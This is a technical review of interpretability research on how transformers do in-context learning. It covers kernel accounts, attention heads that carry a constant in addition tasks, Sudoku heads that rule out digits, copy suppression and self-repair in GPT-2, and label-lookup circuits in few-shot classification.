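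Their theory describes text as the output of hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at each step and produces the next word. Each task has its own starting state. A matrix records how a piece of text x changes the probabilities of the states. If t(x) is the list of that matrix's entries, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = t(x)·Σ⁻¹t(x′),

where Σ is the covariance of those entries in the pretraining text. Han and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches the kernel formula as the number of examples grows. One part of the error bound shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. Another depends on how far the task differs from the pretraining text, and more examples do not remove it.

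With this kernel, the theory describes a linear rule. The support for class c is t(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹ times the sum of t(xᵢ) over the examples of that class, divided by a denominator that is the same for all classes. As long as the denominator is positive, the choice between two classes depends on a weighted sum of the entries of t(x). A linear-attention head with W = Σ⁻¹ uses the same rule. Softmax attention exponentiates the dot product, so its rule is generally not linear. Han and colleagues call the link between their kernel and attention a loose analogy.

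They looked for this computation in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They calculated each head's vote by weighting the examples' labels by the attention each example received. On the film reviews, the best head's vote matched the model's answer in 89.2 per cent of cases and the true answer in 86.4 per cent. Across six tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63 and 86 per cent of the model's answers.

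This evidence is correlational and comes from the best of many heads. On a two-class task, any head that tracks the correct answer will often agree with an accurate model, whether or not the model uses that head.

The results for MNLI, a task with three classes, are also hard to reconcile. Han and colleagues report that the best head's vote was 97 per cent accurate, GPT-J was 38 per cent accurate, and the two agreed 63 per cent of the time. If these figures all came from the same head and the same queries, agreement could not exceed 41 per cent.

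The 2026 experiments on tabular models add the missing causal test, and these models also suit the theory better than language models do. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the theory cannot explain why language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, or why they often do well with random labels. By contrast, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gave the same predictions when Biloš and colleagues reordered the rows, and their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

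TabICLv2 classifies well from examples even though its attention weights, averaged over heads, do not form a useful kernel. Its final vectors still support one, as the result for the five nearest examples shows. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made this kind of kernel explicit by replacing the last prediction layer of tabular models with one that averages the examples' labels, weighted by similarity. The modified models were about as accurate as existing models on 55 data sets. This result shows that such a rule can be sufficient, but not that the original models use it, because the researchers built the label average into the models.

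## Adding a constant and solving Sudoku: heads that raise and lower scores

Attention alone did not show whether two heads in layer 9 of TabPFNv2 suppress an answer. For a few other tasks, researchers have measured what particular heads output and what happens when those heads are removed.

### Three heads that carry a number

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple task in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each prompt contains five examples of the form x → y, where y = x + k, followed by a new x. The number k is fixed within a prompt but varies from 1 to 30 between prompts. The model has to infer k from the examples, and it answers 87 per cent of prompts correctly.

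To find the heads that carry k, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts with the same k. They added a weighted sum of these averages to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the network. They then adjusted the weights so the model would add k to the new number, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Thirty-three heads ended up with weights above 0.2, and the other 991 with weights below 0.01. Adding the 33 average outputs with equal weights gave an accuracy of 85 per cent.

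Some of these heads may not carry k, and may only signal to later layers that the answer should be a number. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced some heads' outputs with each head's average over all values of k, which removes information about k and keeps the rest. Accuracy was still 83 per cent when only the 11 selected heads in layers 13 and 15 (counting from 0) kept their information about k, and three of those 11 stood out.

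| Heads that keep their information about k | Accuracy without examples (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 2, output multiplied by 6 | 85 |
| Layer 15, head 1, output multiplied by 5 | 83 |
| Layer 13, head 6, output multiplied by 5 | 66 |
| Any other single head, with its best multiplier | at most 19 |
| Layer 15, head 2, not multiplied | 21 |
| Both layer-15 heads, not multiplied | 61 |
| All three heads, not multiplied | 79 |

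Each of the three heads carries enough information to identify k, but its output alone is too weak to control the answer. Their behavior is closer to each raising the score of the same number than to each computing a different part of it.

These tests insert vectors into prompts without examples, at an earlier layer than the one where the heads normally write. Hu and colleagues also tested the heads in ordinary prompts with five examples. Mean ablation of all three heads reduced accuracy from 87 to 43 per cent. When they ablated 20 random sets of three other selected heads, accuracy stayed at 86 per cent or more for 19 of the sets. The three heads are therefore causally important, but 43 per cent is still far above the 3 per cent or so expected from guessing among 30 values, so other components must also carry k or take over when these heads are missing.

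### How the examples add up

Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six directions account for 97 per cent of its variation with k. Keeping only these six directions in each of the three heads reduced accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent. After a change of coordinates, the six components rise and fall periodically with k, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four encode the units digit of k, and the last two encode its approximate size. When Hu and colleagues kept only the units-digit directions in the strongest head, the model usually got the answer's units digit right, even when the full answer was wrong, and when they removed those directions it usually got that digit wrong.

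Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, we can trace the six-dimensional signal back to individual examples. In a prompt whose five examples had different values of k, both attention and signal strength peaked at the y numbers. The signal from each yᵢ matched the direction for its own difference, yᵢ − xᵢ. Earlier layers must therefore have combined xᵢ and yᵢ.

The head's weighted sum works like an ordinary average when the examples agree, but the periodic code can give a different result when they disagree. Suppose two equally weighted examples have k = 1 and k = 9, which lie at 36 and 324 degrees on a circle with a period of 10. The average of the two vectors points to 0 degrees, which represents a units digit of 0, whereas the average of the numbers is 5.

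The signals also depend on one another. For each k, Hu and colleagues measured the strength of the correct signal at each of the five y positions in 100 prompts, then correlated the measurements for every pair of positions. Averaged over all k, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27. This is a strong pattern, because the ten correlations among five quantities cannot add up to less than −2.5. If the five signals had equal variances and weights, their sum would have only about 30 per cent of the variance it would have if they were independent.

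Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples counteract errors in the signals from earlier ones, though they leave the mechanism open. The direction is plausible because later positions in this model can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. However, the correlations show only that a weak signal at one position tends to accompany a strong signal at another. This could also happen without any error correction if later examples contributed less whenever earlier ones had already supplied k. To separate these explanations, a researcher could insert a wrong signal at an early example and check whether later signals move in the opposite direction.

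The aggregation is therefore a sum, but not a plain sum of independent votes. It takes place near the middle of the network, in layers 13 and 15, rather than in the first layer. The three heads write k, and later components still have to add it to the new x. Hu and colleagues also leave open how those components combine the three heads' outputs.

### Sudoku heads that rule out digits

A Sudoku solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Much of the evidence about a cell counts against particular digits, because a digit already present in the cell's row, column or box cannot go there.

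In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on the steps of a program that solves Sudoku puzzles. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 729 possible placements of a digit in a cell. It completely solved 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new puzzles.

Linear probes on the middle layers identified with perfect accuracy whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box. Probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80 per cent accurate. The network therefore represents the board mainly in terms of rows, columns and boxes, the groups to which the rules apply.

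Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested whether the network uses this information. They took a board and the same board after the next move, and copied the second board's values along three directions into the first board's residual stream. These directions represent whether the new digit is present in its row, column and box. After this change at layer 4, the network responded as if the digit were already in place. The score of the correct move fell by about 25 logits, from an average of 16.8, and the network chose a different move in more than 99 per cent of cases. About 73 per cent of the new choices were valid on the original board.

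Many middle-layer heads attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. For example, a head that covers a column consistently lowers a digit's score in every cell of that column if the digit is already there, and raises it if the digit is absent. One head can change nine placements at once partly because related placements, such as those that share a row and a digit, have similar output directions, with a cosine of about 0.2.

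For three of these heads, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced each head's output at the end of the puzzle's clues with its average over other puzzles. They then measured the scores of placements that were illegal because the digit was already in the head's region. As a control, they made the same measurement in a region of the same type that the head does not cover.

| Head | Region it covers | Change in illegal placements' logits | Change in control region |
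|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 (L4H6) | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5, head 8 (L5H8) | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6, head 3 (L6H3) | Box 5 (the centre) | +0.937 | −0.108 |

A rise of 1.426 logits multiplies the odds of an illegal placement by about four, relative to a placement whose score does not change. The small negative changes in the control regions show that ablating a head does not make all illegal moves more likely.

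The test does not measure how often the network would make an illegal move without one of these heads. A rise of one or two logits may be too small to cause an illegal move, since the best move often has a much higher score. The test also does not separate the head's direct effect on the output from changes that later layers might make in response to the ablation.

### How vetoes add up to a choice

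Suppose a cell's row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 3, 5 and 6, and its box contains 2, 7 and 8. Suppose also that one head checks each of these three regions, adding 0.5 to the score of each digit absent from the region and subtracting 1 from the score of each digit present.

| Digits | Row head | Column head | Box head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
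| 1, 4 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 5, 6 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 7, 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The 9 gets the highest score because it is the only digit whose score no head lowers. This is a linear decision rule whose features are three yes-or-no facts about a digit. Any threshold between 0 and 1.5 separates legal digits from illegal ones. The heads can lower scores by different amounts, as long as each gives a lower score to a digit that is present than to one that is absent.

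Adding the vetoes does not determine which cell to fill next, because a legal digit scores 1.5 whether or not it is the only legal digit in its cell. To find a cell with just one legal digit, the network has to count the candidates in each cell, and a sum computed separately for each digit cannot do this.

The final MLP performs this step. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in it that each respond when a particular cell has exactly one candidate left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two. When a neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, so the highest-scoring digit in that cell stays the same. The correct digit already ranks first within its cell before the final MLP in 98.8 per cent of these forced placements, so the MLP mainly determines which cell to fill.

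On 1,000 boards with two forced cells, Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The correct placement's score fell by 11.4 logits and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other forced cell rose slightly. The heads' vetoes and the neurons' response are therefore different parts of the decision. Only the vetoes resemble a linear vote, though they extend over several middle layers.

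### Negative heads in language models

The idea that a head can suppress an answer comes largely from research on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gives a drink to someone and stop just before that person's name. The right completion is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of sentences, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

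Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, do most of the forwarding. They attend to Mary and raise the score of her name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 make this possible by reducing the name movers' attention to John, whose name appears twice. OV alignment could miss these four heads because they can rule out John without directly lowering the score of his name.

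Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 also attend to Mary, but they lower the score of her name. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names, which increased the correct name's lead. They speculated that these negative heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid a large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

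A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general account of the layer-10 head, L10H7, which works in three steps.

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they may predict "love".
2. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

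L10H7 suppresses Mary in the name task because the name movers have already predicted her. That prediction is correct, so the suppression reduces the margin, but not by enough to change the answer.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the scores if it attended to each token (word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, it was that same token.

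McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else from its output. What remained preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predicted probabilities. By another measure, the absolute change in loss, the same test recovered only 45 per cent. Parts of the test also preserved more than half of the effect of many heads that do not suppress copying. The evidence is stronger for the output side of the mechanism than for the attention side. When they calculated attention from the predicted words alone, they recovered 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent after adding related words and fitted corrections.

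On ordinary text, L10H7 increases the loss almost as often as it reduces it, but on average it lowers the loss. McDougall and colleagues also found likely copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia, another family of language models.

### Compensation after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name. They had expected the model to fail. They suggested that it had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

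Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in an answer's score and the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

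Several mechanisms contribute to self-repair.

- **Less suppression.** When the name movers no longer predict Mary, the negative heads attend to her less and lower her score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the repair in this task to the two negative heads.
- **Backup heads.** Some later heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, these heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.
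- **Erasing neurons.** If a head adds 1 logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 0.3.
- **Normalisation.** Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and so enlarges everything that remains.

The last mechanism, normalisation, works without any component changing its behaviour. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to an answer's score of 15. If the head is ablated and normalisation enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2 per cent, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation replaces about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

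Compensation makes it hard to say how much one head contributes to a decision. In the addition task, the 43 per cent accuracy after ablation could come from heads that always carry k or from heads that begin to do so once the main three are removed. In the Sudoku network, the increase of 1.4 logits includes any changes in later layers' outputs, so the head's direct effect in lowering the score could be larger or smaller.

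Rushing and Nanda recommend precautions like those described earlier for the Task A network, such as avoiding zero ablation. But if other heads can fully replace a head with a large direct contribution, the model does not need that head, even though it supplies the evidence in the intact model. Its importance therefore depends on whether we are asking about its role in the intact model or the effect of removing it.

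### What suppression is for

In the cases above, suppression may serve at least three purposes, and each requires a head to read something different.

| Purpose | Main case | What the head must read | Expected result of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out candidates | Sudoku heads | Which answers break a rule | Illegal answers gain |
| Correcting errors | Copy suppression in "love and war" | An earlier, possibly wrong prediction | Early errors persist |
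| Reducing overconfidence | L10H7 | An earlier prediction, right or wrong | Predictions become more extreme |

The evidence is strongest for heads ruling out candidates, because ablating the Sudoku heads raised the scores of illegal moves only in the regions those heads cover. A Sudoku head can lower a digit's score even if no earlier component has raised it, because the digit's presence in the region is enough to rule it out.

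An error-correcting head's output depends on an earlier prediction or signal. Copy suppression is an example when it prevents a mistaken repetition. The negative correlations in the addition task suggest something similar, but nobody has tested this causally. Rushing and Nanda found heads that respond in this way to their own output. When they added such a head's output to its input, the head wrote less of it.

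Copy suppression also lowers correct predictions, which makes sense if its purpose is to reduce overconfidence. Log loss rewards this in training because extra confidence in an almost certain correct answer reduces the loss only slightly, while a confident mistake increases it a lot. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 stood out among the model's heads in how much it reduced overconfidence. They also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this result and may be a slip. They suggest that the head might have formed to stop naive copying, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect. *The Hydra Effect* finds that late MLPs also tend to lower the score of the most probable word, so attention heads are not the only components that do this.

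A negative sign also cancels the average label in He and colleagues' regression pairs, and in few-shot classification it lets some heads lower the score of the latest example's label.

### Which meaning could fit the Gaussian task

Chaudhry and Gadkari write that first-layer heads compute partial statistics "via forwarding and suppression". In their network, this phrase cannot refer to copy suppression or any other correction of an earlier vote. Before the first attention step, the query's position contains no information about which class the examples support, and heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a first-layer head has no earlier vote to correct, although a second-layer head does.

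Ruling out one digit in Sudoku leaves eight others, but with only two classes, ruling out one is the same as supporting the other. In Task A, evidence against class 0 and evidence for class 1 change the same output number, so a head that suppresses class 0 on one query may just be forwarding correct evidence.

First-layer heads could also oppose each other in a fixed way learned during training. One head's output could cancel an unwanted constant in another's, as in the regression pairs. The heads could also reduce overconfidence this way, but training could do the same by making the original votes smaller.

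Chaudhry and Gadkari also use "suppress" in another sense. For Task B, they suggest that the network "suppresses early voting" because its first-layer heads write almost nothing along the output direction. This is different from lowering an answer's score.

The simplest interpretation for Task A is therefore that some heads' contributions favour class 1 and others favour class 0. To test this, a researcher could record each head's signed contribution on many queries and correlate it with the true LLR. A head that forwards the evidence would show a positive correlation, one that reverses it would show a negative correlation, and one that only supplies a constant would show none.

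## Few-shot classification in language models

Language models can also classify from labelled examples. A prompt might label complaints about meals "bar" and sentences about pleasant evenings "foo", then end with a new sentence and an arrow. In the preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have three to four billion weights, choose the label. They found that the early and middle layers prepare a lookup, which many later heads carry out. Under the voting account, early heads would instead write evidence for "foo" or "bar" at the final arrow, and these contributions would add up to the answer.

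### Paired prompts and controls

Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. The margin is the log-odds between the two classes, the same kind of quantity that a linear rule computes for Gaussian clouds.

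Most of the experiments compare two prompts that match token for token except in one place. Activation patching between the two shows which activations carry the difference. The researchers also use mean ablation, and compare each result with the effect of ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. They choose each group of heads on one set of prompts and test it on another.

| Change in Qwen3-4B | Effect on margin (nats) | Control |
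|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | – |
| Give one example a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | +0.08 (new sentence of the same class) |
| Replace the query with one of the other class | −1.33 | – |
| Ablate 20 heads that read labels | −0.74 | +0.02 (20 random heads) |
| Ablate 24 heads that suppress the latest label | +1.39 | +0.22 (24 random heads) |

The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret than their signs. Swapping the labels and replacing the query both reverse the correct answer, so a lookup by class alone should produce effects of about the same size, yet one is five times the other. Differences between the sets of prompts may explain this. Changing one sentence had a much smaller effect in SmolLM3 (−0.33) and Llama (−0.23), although Gao and Gao say replicated effects differ by at most a factor of three.

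### From the examples to an answer

In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the main steps are as follows.

1. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The position of "bar" then holds both the label and the class "complaint".
2. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the query's class at the final arrow.
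3. About ninety heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, attend from the arrow to labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy those labels. Gao and Gao call them readers.
4. Heads in layers 30 to 35 and the late MLPs turn much of what the readers have collected into scores for the labels.

The readers' QK circuits use the stored class to determine where to attend, and their OV circuits copy the label found there. After Gao and Gao exchanged the labels, patching only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect. When they patched the eight most selective readers separately, exchanging the labels produced an effect of −2.16 nats through the values and +0.56 through the keys. Changing one sentence instead produced −0.55 nats through the keys and +0.10 through the values.

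Patching both keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduces the full effect of swapping the labels. Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. Only patches restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, provide evidence about how the model works.

Each reader applies a softmax, so we can write down how much attention the matching labels should receive. Suppose that n of the N examples share the query's class and that their labels score L higher than the other labels. The matching labels' total share of attention is then

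m = n·exp(L) / (n·exp(L) + (N − n) + r),

where r is the combined weight of all other positions. With constants fitted for each head, this formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 Qwen heads on prompts with twelve examples. It failed on prompts with eighteen. One head gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. Extra examples therefore divide a nearly fixed share of attention among themselves, and do not each add another vote of the same size.

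### When a lookup is also a linear rule

Let c be +1 for one class of sentence and −1 for the other, with the labels coded the same way, so y = c in every example. If there are six examples of each class, exp(L) = 4 and r = 12, then the matching labels together get 24/42 of the attention and the others get 6/42. A head that copies the labels with their signs then returns +0.43 for a query of class +1 and −0.43 for a query of class −1.

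This output is 0.43 times the query's c, which is a linear rule with one feature. One gradient step, which averages the products yᵢcᵢ, would make the same decisions. Gao and Gao report no step that resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step, and their account of keys and values supports describing the mechanism as a lookup. But the two algorithms cannot be distinguished by their answers on a task with one two-valued feature, because any rule for such a feature can be written in linear form. A better test would use several features that each give weak evidence, so the model has to weight and combine them.

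The model also has to compute c from the words before the lookup begins, so it is not applying a linear rule to its raw input. For some properties, such as a word's third letter, Gao and Gao found no linear representation of the class at the arrow, and adding examples did not help. When they manually inserted a class signal at the label positions and the query in these prompts, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The later heads could therefore use class information that the earlier layers had not provided.

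### What the early layers contribute

Gao and Gao looked for early votes by ablating each of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 at the final arrow. The largest effect was a 0.037-nat drop in the margin. Ablating three other heads lowered the margin by between 0.02 and 0.03 nats, and ablating any of the remaining 636 changed it by no more than 0.02 in either direction. The head with the largest effect attends almost entirely to the arrows between the examples' sentences and labels. Of the other three, two attend mainly or partly to the query's own words, and none attends mainly to labels.

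The direct contributions to the answer are similar. The average margin on twelve-example prompts was 0.68 nats. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. All other components, including every head in layers 0 to 20, therefore add up to about −0.01. When the query changed class, these three groups accounted for −1.23 of the −1.33 nats, leaving about −0.10 for everything else.

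These measurements are strong evidence against large early votes at the arrow in this task, but early heads are still important at other positions. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label, and so detect whether it has occurred before. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this information at the arrow, where it forms a signal that Gao and Gao call a gate.

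The gate controls how much the readers attend to the first position in the prompt. This position is an attention sink, where heads put attention they do not use elsewhere. When no label repeats, some readers put most of their attention on the sink and copy little from the labels. Adding the gate signal lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Adding a random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

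Unlike a vote, a gate favours neither class. If the readers' evidence is +0.7 for one query and −0.7 for another, a gate that halves it gives +0.35 and −0.35. Its effect is closer to multiplying the evidence than to adding to it, and it cannot reverse the answer.

The causal link from the early heads to the answer is less certain than the gate. Ablating the sixteen repetition heads in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels, and adding the gate signal back nearly restored it. Ablating the corresponding heads raised the margin by 0.90 in SmolLM3 and lowered it by 0.39 in Llama. Gao and Gao attribute these results to other information the heads carry, and claim the full link to behaviour only for Qwen.

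*In-Context Fixation* (2026) provides a possible counterexample. It studies a failure in which models answer with the labels they have just seen, even when those labels make no sense. Patching identified a circuit centred on layer 7, and four heads in three layers restored 87.6 per cent of the effect. Because patching measures a head's total effect, including what later layers do with its output, the result shows that fairly early heads can strongly influence the answer, but not that they contribute to it directly.

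Early votes might still occur in a smaller network, which has fewer layers to prepare a lookup. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of their task. One or two readers in the last layer were enough, and earlier layers again stored the classes at the labels. A gate appeared only when repeated labels were the only sign that the examples would help. But this network also took discrete words as input, so the result does not show what Chaudhry and Gadkari's network does with Gaussian features.

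### A sum over many late heads

No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. Changing the margin by 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four heads, because one head can move from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, when the query switched class, 14 heads supplied half of the change in margin and 46 supplied 80 per cent.

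The voting account requires this addition, but it happens near the end of the network, after earlier heads have stored the classes, written the query's class and opened the gate. If the label positions didn't contain the sentence's class, the late heads would have no basis for choosing between the labels. Adding their outputs is the last step of the decision, so additivity alone doesn't show where the decision begins.

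Part of the readers' effect on the final sum passes through later components. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on a prompt with the opposite answer, which lowered the margin by 1.08 nats. The effect shrank to 0.81 nats when they kept the late heads from responding, and to 0.39 when they also kept the late MLPs from responding. So about a third of the readers' effect reached the output directly. In Llama, blocking the later components did not reduce the effect, which suggests that the readers contribute more directly to the sum in that model.

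Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the small output of each one, but the readers probably also contribute different information. Ablating 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels, and multiplying the other three readers' outputs by four recovered only about half of the loss. With symbol-like labels such as "foo", it recovered almost nothing. If small outputs were the only reason for needing many readers, amplifying a few should have made up for the loss of the others.

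### Heads that lower the latest label

The reader heads attend more to recent labels, which biases the model towards the last one. Twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34 lower that label's score, much as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 lowers the score of a word that is already in the prompt. Without these 24 heads, the model prefers whichever label came last.

A head can correct for recency bias without changing the evidence about class. Suppose the match between classes contributes 1 nat to the correct label's score, and recency adds 0.6 to the last label's score. The margin is then 1.6 when the correct label comes last and 0.4 when it does not. If a head subtracts 0.6 from the last label's score, the margin is 1 in both cases.

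In this example, the average margin is 1 with or without the suppressing head if each label comes last equally often. But in Qwen, ablating the 24 heads nearly tripled the average margin, so the heads must do more than correct for recency. They may also reduce the evidence from correctly matched labels. In Llama, ablating 24 heads of this type raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Ablating any single head of this type changed it by at most 0.12 nats, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

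Some of these heads also counteract the meaning of the label words. When the labels were the concept's own words, such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's average margin was 5.40 nats. When Gao and Gao exchanged the two words, so that "animal" marked sentences about food, the margin in favour of the examples' labelling was 0.35. If evidence from the examples (R) and from word meaning (P) simply adds, then

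R + P = 5.40 and R − P = 0.35,

so R is about 2.9 nats and P about 2.5. Most of P seems to come from outside the readers, because removing MLPs other than the late ones cost 3.8 nats with these labels and only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. Gao and Gao found readers and suppressing heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the larger models, the examples' evidence grew faster than that from word meaning, and the margin with exchanged words rose from about zero to 1.05 nats.

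### Whether each example contributes independently

A linear rule can sum one term per example because no term depends on the others. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether a language model can work this way. They used Gemma-2 2B and five tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming a country's capital. They could replace the information passing between any two positions in the prompt with information from a prompt of random words.

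The researchers first kept only the routes from each example's input to its own output, from those outputs to the final position, and from the query to the final position. Each example could then contribute to the answer but not affect the other examples. On three tasks, this reduced model reached at least 85 per cent of the full model's accuracy, but on capitalisation and capitals it fell below 60 per cent. With ten examples, restoring the routes between them brought all five tasks to at least 90 per cent. Information passes between examples mostly in the lower half of the network, while the final position collects the results in the middle and upper layers.

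The exchange between examples matters more when some of them are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so an example with this verb fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model was still 95 per cent accurate, but the version with independent examples fell from its usual 93 per cent to 56. Bakalova and colleagues then took the three clear examples' representations from a prompt without ambiguous examples and had the final position read those instead, and accuracy dropped sharply. The representations of the clear examples must therefore have changed in response to the ambiguous ones, so early layers influence the answer partly by changing what each example contributes.

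In Gemma, the final position's attention to an example did not depend on the example's similarity to the query, unlike the readers' attention in Gao and Gao's models. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Every country–capital pair illustrates the same relation, so any pair can help with any query, whereas in a two-class prompt only examples of the query's class carry the right label.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the final position combines examples in tasks like Gemma's. They studied function vectors and defined the vector of a prompt as the sum of the outputs of selected heads at its last position. To obtain an example's own vector, they let the last position attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted one weight for each place in the prompt, with the same weights for many prompts:

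v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The average cosine between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variation. Adding the fitted vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the actual vector's effect on accuracy. Some additivity is expected because each attention head outputs a weighted sum over positions. It is more informative that fixed weights and vectors from isolated examples closely approximate the vector for the whole prompt.

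The weights still depend on the kind of prompt. In one ambiguous past-tense task, the heads gave the clear examples 32 per cent of their attention to examples when the examples could not exchange information, and 61 per cent when they could. Wang and colleagues also note that later layers may use the vector in nonlinear ways. Their evidence supports a sum over examples inside certain heads, but nonlinear steps could still occur before and after that sum.

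### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as competing explanations of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so the model can repeat that token. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

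The researchers identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random sequences. To find function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on a task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Few heads ranked at the top on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. When the researchers ablated induction heads, they therefore spared any that were also in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and when they ablated function-vector heads, they spared any in the top 2 per cent by induction score.

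With this precaution, ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads did. Induction heads were usually in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper, so in these results, too, the most important heads came after the first few layers.

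Gao and Gao nevertheless describe their reader heads as a kind of induction head that matches a sentence's class rather than a particular token. The two findings need not conflict, because a test with repeated random tokens would not detect a head that matches classes. In Llama, the sixteen heads that Gao and Gao selected by an ordinary induction score interfered with the lookup. These sixteen heads kept some reader heads' attention on the first position, and ablating the sixteen raised the margin by about a nat.
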